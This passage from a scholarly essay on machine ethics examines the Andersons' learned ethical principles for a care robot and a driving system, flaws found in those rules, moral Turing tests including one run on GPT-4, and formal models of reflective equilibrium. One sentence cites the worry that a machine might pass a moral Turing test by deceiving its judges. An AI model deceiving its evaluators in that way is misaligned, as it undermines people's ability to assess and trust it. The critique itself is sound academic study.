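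The robot's principle also differs from MedEthEx's. MedEthEx recommends challenging a patient's refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous. According to Scientific American, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This rule has no condition about full autonomy, although the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult. MedEthEx would accept the decision of the man who refused an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, but this robot would give him reminders and email his doctor. Presumably the Andersons dropped the condition because a Nao cannot judge why somebody refuses. That may be reasonable for a robot that only reminds and reports, but it is a moral choice, and readers can see it only because both rules are in writing.

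### Ranking six actions

A later version of the robot, which the Andersons call a value driven agent, chooses among six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has not moved for a while, warn a patient that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe it in simulation and in a real robot. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out its procedure:

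1. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" or "refused medication".
2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into a table that gives each action a value for each of seven duties.
3. The robot sorts the actions with its principle, which has ten clauses, and carries out the one at the top.

In their example, a medication is due, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The table omits the duties to interact with the patient and to prevent immobility because every action scores zero on both.

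| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle ranks the actions in the order shown, so the robot warns the patient. Each step in the ranking has its own clause:

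- Warning beats notifying by clause 5, under which an action wins if it is no worse on any duty, apart from a small loss of readiness. The two actions differ only in that notifying interferes more with the patient's autonomy.
- Notifying beats seeking a task by clause 7. This requires an action to do better on preventing harm, and sets no limit on how much worse it may do on autonomy.
- Seeking a task beats charging by clause 4, because it does more good and costs only some readiness.
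- Charging beats engaging by clause 5, because it does better on readiness and equally well on everything else.
- Engaging beats reminding by clauses 5 and 8. Clause 8 favours the action that keeps commitments better.

Liao and colleagues also list clause 8 for the fourth step, but charging and engaging have the same value for commitments, so the clause does not hold on the printed numbers. This is another error that readers can correct in a published trace, and it doesn't change the ranking.

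A nurse could follow this explanation and might well object to clause 7, which lets a small gain in preventing harm outweigh any loss of autonomy. But the robot itself could not give the explanation. In the same paper, the Andersons and Liao acknowledge that this version cannot explain its actions because much of its knowledge remains implicit. This is surprising, since the GenEth paper had presented explanation as a main benefit of principles four years earlier. The information needed for an explanation was there, but nobody had built the component to assemble it.

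Liao and colleagues propose tracing the rule's decisions with formal argumentation, a method for working out which of several conflicting arguments to accept. An action starts with an argument in its favour if it satisfies at least one duty. Engaging and reminding satisfy none, which leaves four candidates. Every clause that ranks one candidate above another becomes an attack on the lower one. The argument for warning defeats the other three and is not attacked itself. The robot could therefore answer "Why didn't you notify the nurse?" by citing the attack that defeated that option, which is based on clause 5.

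The same method can handle faulty perceptions. The older version could not detect contradictory inputs, such as the robot sensing both a low and a full battery. Liao and colleagues add rules under which a low battery counts against a full one, but a full battery counts against a low one only if the battery is working normally. If the robot has information that the battery is faulty, the rules imply that the charge is low. The explanation then covers the facts behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

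### Where the trace stops

The decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained with examples, comes between the perceptions and the clauses. The robot's principle does not explain the numbers each action gets. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows a table for another situation, in which the robot chooses to remind the patient. In that table, reminding gets 1 for keeping commitments and every other action gets −1. In the later example, after the refusal, reminding gets −1 and the others get 0. The robot has presumably kept its commitment to the doctor by then, but it is not obvious why a second reminder should violate it.

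The point that charging gets for readiness is also questionable, because the battery is already full. More seriously, none of the ten perceptions records how important the drug is. The same perceptions always lead to the same values, so refusing a vitamin pill and refusing a heart drug count as equally harmful. The 2010 robot got the seriousness of the harm from the overseer. A reviewer who read only the ten clauses would see a duty to minimise harm and not suspect that the robot no longer distinguished small harms from large ones.

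The decision tree is also readable, so a reviewer could print it and see which perceptions lead to which numbers, but not why the ethicist chose those numbers.

The same is true of the verdicts at the other end of the trace. A positive case records the verdict and the differentials, but not why the ethicists weighed the duties as they did. If a patient asks why autonomy was outweighed, the trace leads to another case in which it was outweighed. For MedEthEx, a reader can turn to Buchanan and Brock's book, which discusses similar cases at length. Where the project's own ethicist supplied the verdict, the verdict and differentials may be the only record.

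The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks a care robot's justification should not end here. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) argues that moral decisions must address the concerns of the people they affect, so designers should ask patients, relatives and carers what matters to them. On this view the Andersons' three medical duties are also too coarse. They do not separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a robot collects. The learned rule is also the same for everyone, although some old people may welcome frequent checks that others may find intolerable.

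Misselhorn would have the robot present its user with scenarios, work out how that person ranks values such as autonomy, health and privacy, and keep adjusting the ranking as the user comments on its decisions. Each decision would then trace back to the patient's own priorities, which would justify it to the patient better than ethicists' judgments about other people. Outsiders would find the decisions harder to review, because each robot would follow a different ranking that keeps changing. The Andersons could adopt part of the proposal without giving up their rule, by letting a patient's stated preferences affect the autonomy values.

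### A fault in the driving rule

Any one of the driving rule's lane, collision and harm clauses is enough to make an action preferable, so two of them can support opposite actions, as they may in Arvan's motorway example.

Suppose a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not begun to brake, as in case 6, but this time the next lane is clear. The system can take control and steer into that lane, or leave the driver alone. The numbers below are illustrative values on GenEth's scale, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm.

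| | Take control and steer away | Leave the driver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duty values | (0, −1, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0, −1) |
| Differentials in its favour | (0, −2, −2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 2, 0, −2) |
| Clause that holds | Harm: Δharm ≥ 1 | Lane: Δlane ≥ 1 |

The rule ranks each action above the other, because the harm clause places no condition on the lane and the lane clause places no condition on harm. The contradiction remains even when the harm is as bad as the scale allows, because the lane clause does not limit how bad the harm can be.

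According to Anderson and Anderson, two actions that rank equally are equally good, and the system may choose either. Liao and colleagues state that when each action beats the other, there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". This is sensible for a real tie, but here it makes killing a pedestrian as acceptable as crossing a white line.

The tie also makes some sets of actions impossible to rank consistently. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as a transitive relation that divides actions into groups, ranked from best to worst, with equally good actions in the same group. Suppose the system could also brake in lane and barely touch the pedestrian, and harm is scored −2 for leaving the driver alone, 0 for braking and 1 for steering away. Steering away then ties with both other options because lane-keeping conflicts with harm, but braking clearly beats leaving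 the driver alone. No ranking into groups fits all three results. A sorting routine that starts with the order "leave alone, steer, brake" and swaps neighbours only when the later one clearly beats the earlier would leave the order unchanged, with hitting the pedestrian at full speed ranked first.

An ethicist could repair this fault by entering the pedestrian case with the verdict that the system should steer away. The program would then have to add a condition such as Δharm ≥ −1 to the lane clause. All six earlier verdicts would hold, but the rule would still rank each action above the other when the choice is between leaving the lane and hitting a parked car, because the lane and collision clauses conflict in the same way.

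GenEth missed this fault because it checks its rule only against the cases it has seen. In case 6 the driver cannot change lanes, and in case 1, where the driver does change lanes, both actions have the same lane value. A reviewer can check any two clauses for conflict by adding their minimums duty by duty, using the lowest possible differential where a clause sets no minimum. The clauses can favour opposite actions only if the sum is zero or less for every duty. For the lane and harm clauses, the sums are 1 − 2 = −1 for lane, −4 + 1 = −3 for harm, and negative for the rest, so these clauses can conflict.

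All ten pairs of clauses in the driving rule fail this test. In 12,995 of the 18,225 possible sets of differentials, about 71 percent, each action supersedes the other. For MedEthEx the figure was 151 of 729, or 21 percent. Many of the driving sets will never arise on a road, so 71 percent is not an estimate of how often a car would face a tie. A program could quickly run this check and present each conflict to the ethicist for a verdict.

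The robot's ten-clause principle does much better, since only two of its 45 pairs of clauses can conflict. One conflict arises when an action does one or two degrees more good for the patient but is exactly three degrees worse for the robot's readiness. However, the conditions that prevent contradictions also make the principle harder to read. It contains more than fifty conditions, while the driving rule contains nine.

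### Do people understand learned rules?

Researchers have tested how well people use rules like these, though on tasks other than ethical ones. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI, proposed a demanding standard that requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues applied this standard to ILP in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their participants could not work out a concept that depends on relations between things from examples, but they could apply it correctly when they saw the definition that an ILP program had learned.

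That is encouraging for the Andersons, who also expect a program to put into words principles that ethicists follow but cannot state. In another experiment in the same paper, people understood a program less well when it was more complex and when its intermediate concepts had meaningless names. The Andersons' clauses have no intermediate concepts, and the duties in them have familiar names. But these names can mislead a reader who assumes that "harm" includes something the scale leaves out.

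*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, a 2021 follow-up by Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, found that a learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Participants learned to play simple two-person games, some with a rule that a program had learned. The rule helped when it was simple enough to absorb and took less effort to apply than working out the move directly. Otherwise, participants who saw it did significantly worse than those who learned without it.

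In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues examined length and structure more closely in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They varied the complexity of decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules much like the Andersons' clauses, across three tasks and two subject areas. People took longer to use more complex sets. New intermediate concepts slowed them most, a larger set slowed them less, and repeating a condition in several rules mattered least.

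These experiments measure whether people can apply a rule, which is easier than noticing what is wrong with it. Each driving clause is short enough for anyone to apply, but a person could apply all five correctly without seeing that two of them recommend opposite actions. A more relevant experiment would be to give people a learned principle with a known fault, such as the lane clause, and count how many find it. Researchers could also compare how well people do when shown the clauses, the Andersons' plain-language summary, or a few cases in which the rule gives a bad answer.

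## Testing the rule against ethicists

Reading a rule can expose faults like the one in the driving principle, but it doesn't show how often the rule's output matches ethicists' answers. The Andersons measure this with the Ethical Turing Test. A machine and several ethicists respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine's score is the share of its answers that match the ethicists' answers.

### The moral Turing test

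In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a way to judge whether a machine is intelligent without first agreeing on what intelligence is. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics, where people also disagree about definitions. They considered three versions:

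1. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine about morality and tries to identify the machine.
2. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all clues to their identity removed, and again tries to identify the machine.
3. The interrogator reads similar pairs and says which agent behaved less morally. The machine passes if the interrogator does not pick it more often than the person.

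The second version shifts the focus from conversation to action, but a machine could fail it by behaving noticeably better than people do. The third version removes that problem, but people often behave badly, so a machine could do as well as they do and still be unacceptable. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) mention the same worry, that being indistinguishable from humans "might set too low a standard".

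The Andersons responded by replacing the ordinary person with a trained ethicist. In 2007 they also wanted to compare the principles that the machine and the ethicist used to justify their answers. The test they reported in 2014 compares only the answers, so a machine could pass it with a bad principle that happened to give the right ones. This omission is surprising because the project's main advantage is that people can read the machine's principle.

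### GenEth's score

Anderson and Anderson put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, including the project's own. The questions came from all four domains for which GenEth had produced principles. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 percent. The project's ethicist agreed on all 28 questions, two others on 25 each, another on 24 and the last on 21. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five did on 17 of them.

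Anderson and Anderson wrote in their 2014 abstract that the test "verified" the principles, and they kept the word in the 2018 journal version. A machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but they don't define "significant."

The system clearly did better than guessing. If each question offers the two actions in its dilemma, a coin toss would match an ethicist half the time, or on about 70 of the 140 answers. It would match 21 or more of one ethicist's 28 answers only about once in 160 attempts. Beating chance is a weak test, though, for a rule that a program learned from an ethicist's verdicts.

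### Recounting the answers

The published totals also show that the ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers on the 11 questions that were not unanimous. The majority always agreed with the system, so no question had more than two dissenters. Five questions must therefore have had one dissenter and the other six must have had two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so all the dissenters were among the four outside ethicists.

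| Questions | All five ethicists (for and against the system) | The four outside ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

The outside ethicists were evenly divided on six questions, and the project's ethicist cast the deciding vote. Anderson and Anderson infer from the majorities that these ethicists had reached a consensus on all 28 dilemmas. A three-to-two vote is a weak consensus, especially when one of the three helped build the system. If the disagreement on these six questions was genuine, the Andersons' consensus requirement means that a machine should not have answered them.

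Without the project's ethicist, the score falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. The system still agreed with the four outside ethicists more often than they agreed with one another. Comparing every pair of them on all 28 questions gives 168 comparisons, and the two ethicists agreed in 129 of these, or 77 percent. This comparison is a better argument for GenEth than the 88 percent, although the Andersons don't make it.

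The recount also shows that no system could have scored higher, because on every question GenEth gave either the most popular answer or, among the outside ethicists, one of two equally popular answers. But a system that gave the opposite answer on all six tied questions would also have matched 95 of the outside ethicists' answers, so the test cannot show which of the two systems is better.

Anderson and Anderson argue that the test holds a principle to the highest standards and gives evidence of improvement as the number of matches increases. With a count, unlike a general impression, a team that learned a new rule could repeat the test and see whether the score had gone up. On these 28 questions, however, a better rule could not have raised the score, because the remaining mismatches all come from disagreement among the ethicists.

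The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This might clear up some misunderstandings, but it would also tell the ethicists which features to think about. An ethicist who has just read that the driver's autonomy and the speed limit are at stake is less likely to raise other features. Some of the improvement would then come from the wording and would not be evidence for the rule.

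### Old questions and new ones

GenEth had learned its principles from about 60 percent of the cases used as questions. The results figure marks 17 such cases, which leaves 11 new ones.

A complete and consistent rule reproduces every verdict it was trained on, so the system's answers to the 17 old questions could only repeat those verdicts. An outside ethicist who disagreed with one of these answers was rejecting the training verdict, which means the case lacked the consensus that the method requires. Only the new questions can show whether the rule works beyond its training cases.

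The figure marks the training cases with dashes and shades the disagreements, so readers could use it to score the new questions separately. Anderson and Anderson give only the overall result, which allows a wide range of scores on the new questions. If all 17 disagreements were on old questions, the outside ethicists agreed with the system on every new one. If all 17 were on the 11 new questions, the ethicists agreed with the system in only 27 of 44 answers, or 61 percent, which is not far above guessing.

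Anderson and Anderson describe two of the new questions, both about driving. In one, the driver is alone and starts to brake for a bale of hay. Unlike in training case 4, no vehicle is close behind. The car presumably stops in time whether or not the system takes control, so the two actions differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy. The differentials are therefore the same as in training case 1, in which the driver moves into a clear lane. Although the question was new to the ethicists, the training data already contained its answer.

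In the other question, the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. This is a better test because the six training verdicts left the case open. The rule's answer depends on the speed values. With those from the hospital case, it recommends taking control. If the value for leaving the driver alone is 0 instead, the speed clause favours taking control and the autonomy clause favours leaving the driver alone, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The 2014 paper gives neither the values nor the system's answer.

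GenEth cannot take a written question as input, so someone had to convert all 11 new questions into duty values. If that person already had an opinion about the right answers, the score partly reflects that opinion.

### Arvan's objections to the test

Arvan, whose trilemma concerns the meaning of moral terms, also makes two objections to the test itself. (He gives the number of questions as 24, but 140 answers from five ethicists make 28.)

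Arvan first objects that the test counts errors without considering how serious they are. We judge a wrong decision partly by how far it departs from the right one. VIKI, the film computer from his trilemma, agrees with people nearly all the time before enslaving them. He concludes that matching people in 99 percent of cases is unacceptable if the other 1 percent are horrendous.

The score on GenEth's eight driving questions doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. If one system's only mistake is to stop the mildly speeding driver, and another's only mistake is to let a driver hit the pedestrian in case 6, each gets seven of the eight questions right and scores 88 percent.

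A short test is also likely to miss rare errors. A rule that is wrong in 1 percent of cases has about a 75 percent chance of answering 28 questions without a mistake. To show at the usual 5 percent significance level that the error rate is below 1 percent, a team would need 299 new cases without an error. Even a perfect score on GenEth's 11 new questions would be fairly weak evidence, because a rule that is wrong in 24 percent of such cases would get all 11 right about one time in 20.

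Arvan also objects that the cases are too simple. He thinks high agreement about whether to avoid a bale of hay is "neither surprising nor morally impressive", since the test leaves out the questions on which ethicists and laypeople disagree widely. The consensus requirement does tend to produce easy cases, but the outside ethicists were divided on 11 of the 28 questions, so they can't have found every question easy.

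Short descriptions may be part of the cause. "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit" leaves out whether the road is empty or runs past a school, so two ethicists with the same principles might imagine different roads. Arvan could reply that real driving is full of such details, and that a system has to handle them correctly.

### Is matching the right standard?

Other critics object to moral Turing tests in general. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue that the versions by Allen, Varner and Zinser test how well a machine converses, whereas morality is mainly about what an agent does. This seems unfair to the second and third versions, which use descriptions of actions. GenEth's test doesn't involve conversation either, but it uses only written cases in which somebody has already worked out what is at stake. A care robot has to work this out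 for itself. Even if the rule in the Andersons' later robot matched the ethicists on every written question, the robot would still treat refusing a vitamin pill and refusing a heart drug alike.

Thomas and Hussain also cite Arnold and Scheutz, who reject moral Turing tests because the tests are based on imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving its judges, or give acceptable answers from inadequate reasoning. It might also do no better than people when it could do better. Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification, in which designers build transparent, accountable reasoning that reliably indicates how the system will behave.

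Some of this does not apply to GenEth, because a list of thresholds cannot deceive anyone and its reasoning is open to inspection. Verification suits the Andersons' rules better than their own test does. Comparing the driving rule's clauses in pairs shows that it gives contradictory advice about the pedestrian. The driving questions could not reveal this, because none of them, as described, offers a choice between leaving the lane and hitting someone. Verification can show that a rule never contradicts itself, but the Andersons still need ethicists to judge whether its answers are right.

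The ethicists may be wrong too. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarises an argument by Gonzalo Génova, Valentín Moreno Pelayo and M. Rosario González Martín that ethics is not an imitation game. They argue that if engineers programmed cars to follow the answers of visitors to the Moral Machine website, whatever the majority preferred would count as right, even if it reflected only custom or bias. The Andersons avoid part of this problem by asking ethicists, but their test still treats the ethicists' answers as correct.

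The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* asks whether an AI overseeing the Tuskegee syphilis study would have questioned its ethics. From 1932 to 1972, US health officials in that study left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The essay proposes a Turing test for bioethics that requires novelty and "corrective vision", the ability to see that something needs correcting. If the officials who approved the study had been the judges in a test that scored machines on agreement with its judges, a machine that objected to the study would have scored lower.

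This objection is awkward for the Andersons, who hope that machines will help to advance ethics, because their test would count any advance on the judges' views as an error. It matters less for a robot that reminds patients to take their pills, since few people would want it to have new moral opinions, and matching careful judges is a sensible minimum for it.

Bohn defends moral Turing tests in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot continued the debate with an article in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

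### Language models as the machine

In 2024, researchers ran a modified moral Turing test on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. A representative sample of 299 US adults read moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without knowing the source of each. They rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness, which amounts to passing the third version of the test. But the model failed to pass as human, because participants did better than chance when asked which evaluations came from a computer. This was possibly because its answers seemed too good, which is how Allen, Varner and Zinser thought a machine might fail the second version.

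These ratings measure something different from GenEth's score. Members of the public rated how good the reasoning seemed to them, which gives fluent writers an advantage even when they defend a bad verdict. One strength of the Ethical Turing Test is that eloquence earns no credit.

The essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, from the Cosmos Institute, describes a small project on AI and moral skill that its author began in 2019, when systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless. That changed with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The author and colleagues have since started experiments on the norms of particular domains, which is close to the Andersons' approach of testing one type of dilemma at a time.

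When a language model is tested against ethicists, its training data may have included the dilemmas and the ethicists' discussions of them, so a match might only reflect memorization. Having a model extract principles from MedEthEx's cases has the same drawback.

### A better test

A better test would score new cases separately, as METHAD's designers did. The cases should be new to the rule as well as to the judges. For MedEthEx, only the two cases that dominance leaves open would test what the program added. For the driving rule, the most informative questions would be those where two clauses support opposite actions.

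The test should use more than four judges, none of whom worked on the project. They should answer the questions in different orders, because order affects philosophers' verdicts. GenEth's driving questions included the six training cases in their original order. Someone who does not know the judges' answers should assign duty values to the questions. If two people did this independently, the team could also see how often the rule's answer depends on who assigns the values.

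To weigh the errors, the team could ask the judges beforehand how bad each wrong answer would be. Suppose they gave 100 points to letting the driver hit the pedestrian and, for simplicity, 1 point to each of the other seven mistakes on the driving questions. The system that wrongly stopped the mildly speeding driver would then score 99 percent, and the one that let the driver hit the pedestrian would score 7 percent. GenEth's duty values would be a poor source of weights, because they make a crash involving a bale of hay worse than hitting a pedestrian. Some mistakes should also make the system fail outright, because correct answers to enough easy questions can raise any average.

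The score also needs to appear beside a measure of how far the judges agree with one another, as it did when researchers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on HealthBench. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, also corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50 percent, agreement among the four outside ethicists is about 0.54, and GenEth's agreement with them is about 0.70.

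When the judges are evenly divided, neither answer should count as correct. The test could instead give everyone a third option, that a machine should not make this decision. Seeing when the ethicists chose it would show directly where the consensus ends. GenEth's rule could not choose this option, because it can only rank the two actions. The third option may have been the best answer on the six questions that divided the outside ethicists.

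## Revising principles and verdicts together

When a learned rule conflicts with an ethicist's verdict, either may be wrong. The Andersons say they handle such conflicts by John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which allows revising either the principle or the verdict. Their programs revise only the principle and leave any revision of verdicts to the user.

### Reflective equilibrium

In his 1951 paper on a decision procedure for ethics, Rawls tested principles against the verdicts of competent judges, but he also let principles correct some verdicts. If a principle conflicts with a few verdicts, and people who compare the two come to think the verdicts are mistaken, that counts in the principle's favour. A few years later, Nelson Goodman proposed a similar mutual adjustment between rules of inference and the inferences people accept. Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium"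 in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method that starts with considered judgments, made under conditions like those in the 1951 paper. You then look for principles that account for these judgments and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one or the other, and continue until they agree.

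Suppose a doctor thinks it is right to tell a woman's husband that she has cancer before telling her, as his teachers would have done. He also believes that competent adults should decide who knows about their health. He can find no good reason for an exception here, so he gives up the judgment and keeps the principle.

When a principle conflicts with verdicts about cases, people sometimes revise the principle. British courts could not normally try anyone twice for the same crime. Then DNA testing made it possible to show that some acquitted people were guilty, and the principle clashed with what people thought should happen to them. Britain gave up the strict principle. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report this example in *Reflective equilibrium*. It comes from the philosopher Manuel Cordes, who uses it to show that new facts can force a change in moral principles.

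A narrow equilibrium fits principles to the initial judgments and only smooths out irregularities. A wide equilibrium also accounts for rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, for example, human psychology or what a person is. Rawls preferred the wide version, although he doubted that anyone could complete it.

### How much of the method MedEthEx uses

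Anderson and colleagues write that their method "essentially adopts" Rawls's approach and that MedEthEx's principle "gives credence" to it. Susan Anderson repeats the second claim in Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview.

New cases can change the rule, as they did in GenEth's driving example. The Andersons describe reflective equilibrium as abstracting principles from cases while "permitting modification of these principles when new cases require it". This leaves out the other half of the method, which is revising verdicts about cases in light of the principles.

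When two cases in GenEth contradict each other, the ethicist may also describe them differently or change a verdict, but the verdict then changes only because it contradicts another verdict.

Both programs must fit every verdict they receive, so when a verdict conflicts with a principle, they always revise the principle. For example, MedEthEx's rule recommends trying again to persuade the patient who refused a vaccine against a mild illness because of untrue rumours. If an ethicist said the doctor should accept her refusal, but should try again in the other five kinds of case where harm is at stake and the refusal is not fully autonomous, the program would keep all six verdicts. It would split the harm clause into one clause for cases with both harm and a lost benefit and another for severe harm, and add a third clause for accepting the vaccine refusal.

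An ethicist who followed Rawls might look at these three clauses and wonder whether the vaccine verdict was right. GenEth's users can edit or delete a case by hand, so the ethicist could withdraw the verdict. But the program does not show that the extra clauses result from that one verdict.

MedEthEx's duties come from Ross's theory and biomedical ethics, but no background theory affects how the program learns to weigh them.

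The claim that MedEthEx supports Rawls's method is hard to accept. The program learned a rule from four verdicts, and the team approved its answers in the other 14 cases. No verdict changed, nor did the rule once the program had learned it. The result shows that a program can find a principle behind some verdicts, which is the first step in Rawls's method. Supporting the method would take a dilemma in which ethicists revised both their verdicts and the principle and ended up with better ones.

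### A model that can give up a verdict

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model that adjusts both sides. It represents a topic as a fixed set of sentences with known logical relations. An agent's commitments are the sentences the agent accepts, and a theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model gives each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* a score:

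*Z* = α_A · *A*(*C*, *T*) + α_S · *S*(*T*) + α_F · *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*C*₀ stands for the initial commitments, and the three weights α add up to 1. Each measure has a maximum of 1:

- Account, *A* = 1 − (*d*/*N*)², measures how well the theory matches the commitments. *N* is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once. The penalty *d* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication that the agent has not accepted.
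- Systematicity, *S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)², rewards a theory that implies a lot (*m* sentences) with few principles (*p*).
- Faithfulness, *F* = 1 − (*e*/*N*)², falls with the number *e* of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or denied. New commitments cost nothing.

The agent alternates between picking the theory that gives the highest score for its current commitments and picking the best commitments for that theory. It stops when neither step changes anything.

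The vaccine case shows how this differs from MedEthEx's learner. Let the topic have nine sentences: the ethicist's six verdicts and three principles. The broad principle is to try again if any harm is at stake. The narrower ones are to try again if harm and a lost benefit are both at stake, and to try again if the harm is severe. The broad principle implies the other two and contradicts the vaccine verdict. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, which give these scores:

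| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad principle, vaccine verdict kept | 0.988 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Broad principle, vaccine verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Both narrower principles, with the vaccine verdict as a third | 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.973 |

The agent first adopts the broad principle, because that single principle covers five of the six verdicts. It then reverses the vaccine verdict to match and stops. No other position scores higher. MedEthEx's learner would end up in the third row, which scores higher than the second only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

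The scoring also has a weakness, because the first row is inconsistent yet scores higher than the third, which is consistent. Beisbart and colleagues therefore require an equilibrium to be consistent as well as to have the highest possible score.

A more serious worry is that the model reverses the verdict because keeping it would take two more principles. That does not show that the doctor should press the patient again. The ethicist may have had a good reason for the verdict, such as the mildness of the illness. The model also treats every commitment as equally firm, although its designers say they could easily add weights for firmness. Unlike GenEth's user, the agent cannot add a feature that explains why the vaccine case is different, because the set of sentences is fixed.

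### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during the process and that the process always ends. They ran the process on a topic with seven sentences. In one run, the initial commitments contained a hidden contradiction, and the agent dropped the commitment that was hardest to fit with the others. In another, the commitments fitted two rival principles equally well, and the agent adopted one of them at random.

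They also ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments. The agent reached the highest possible score in 95 percent of them. In three-quarters of those successful runs, the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

Larger tests were less favourable. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model on topics with 12 to 18 sentences. The results were usually consistent, but fairly few were full equilibria, and performance depended heavily on the weights. In the versions where penalties grow linearly rather than quadratically, the best position keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account, so the agent never gives up a verdict. If account has more weight,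 theory and commitments end up in complete agreement.

The number of possible positions is another obstacle. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. The agent can accept, reject or leave open each one, so it has to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every step. Versions that change one sentence at a time are much faster, but they find the best position less often as topics grow.

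The model can also be used to study whether different people would reach the same principles. Brun and colleagues describe a simulation study by Andreas Freivogel in which agents with different initial views rarely reached the same position, though their final views were incompatible less often than their initial ones. Ethicists who each revised their own verdicts would therefore probably move closer together without agreeing on one rule. Using a different model, Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter found that agents were more likely to converge when they could see more of one another's classifications. This is a reason to let ethicists discuss cases before a program learns from their verdicts, but discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the others.

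### Starting from public attitudes

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, adapt the method to public policy. The judgments come from the public, and the people who deliberate about them include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and other citizens. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Collect data on public attitudes and screen them. The researchers check that answers do not depend on wording, order or mood, that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample is representative. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
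2. Compare the remaining attitudes with the main ethical theories and with existing principles and guidelines.
3. Deliberate about a policy, giving more weight to attitudes that several theories support.

They try this on answers from the Moral Machine website about driverless cars.

| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Give everyone an equal chance | Supports it | Supports it | Strong claim to shape policy |
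| Save women before men | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it | Dropped |
| Save the young before the old | Rejects it | Supports it | Probably supports it, at least for large age gaps | Needs more deliberation, and perhaps only large gaps should count |

(Contractualism here means choosing a rule without knowing which of the people affected you will be.)

The second row is a good argument for the procedure. The rule that Awad and colleagues' program learned from the public included unnecessary conditions on sex. The collective procedure would remove a preference about sex for a moral reason, no matter how many people held it.

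The procedure is also lopsided, but in the opposite way from MedEthEx, which changes its principle to fit the verdicts. Savulescu and colleagues keep or discard verdicts according to how well they fit the theories. They do not try to improve the theories, because they want to reach a legitimate policy, not to settle theoretical disputes. The result therefore depends heavily on which theories they include. With these three, the Kantian view loses on numbers and may lose on age, yet it is close to the German commission's ban on distinguishing between victims by age. On numbers, at least, they can show that few people share the Kantian view, since only two of 109 participants in another study would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one life or five.

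### Proposals for language models

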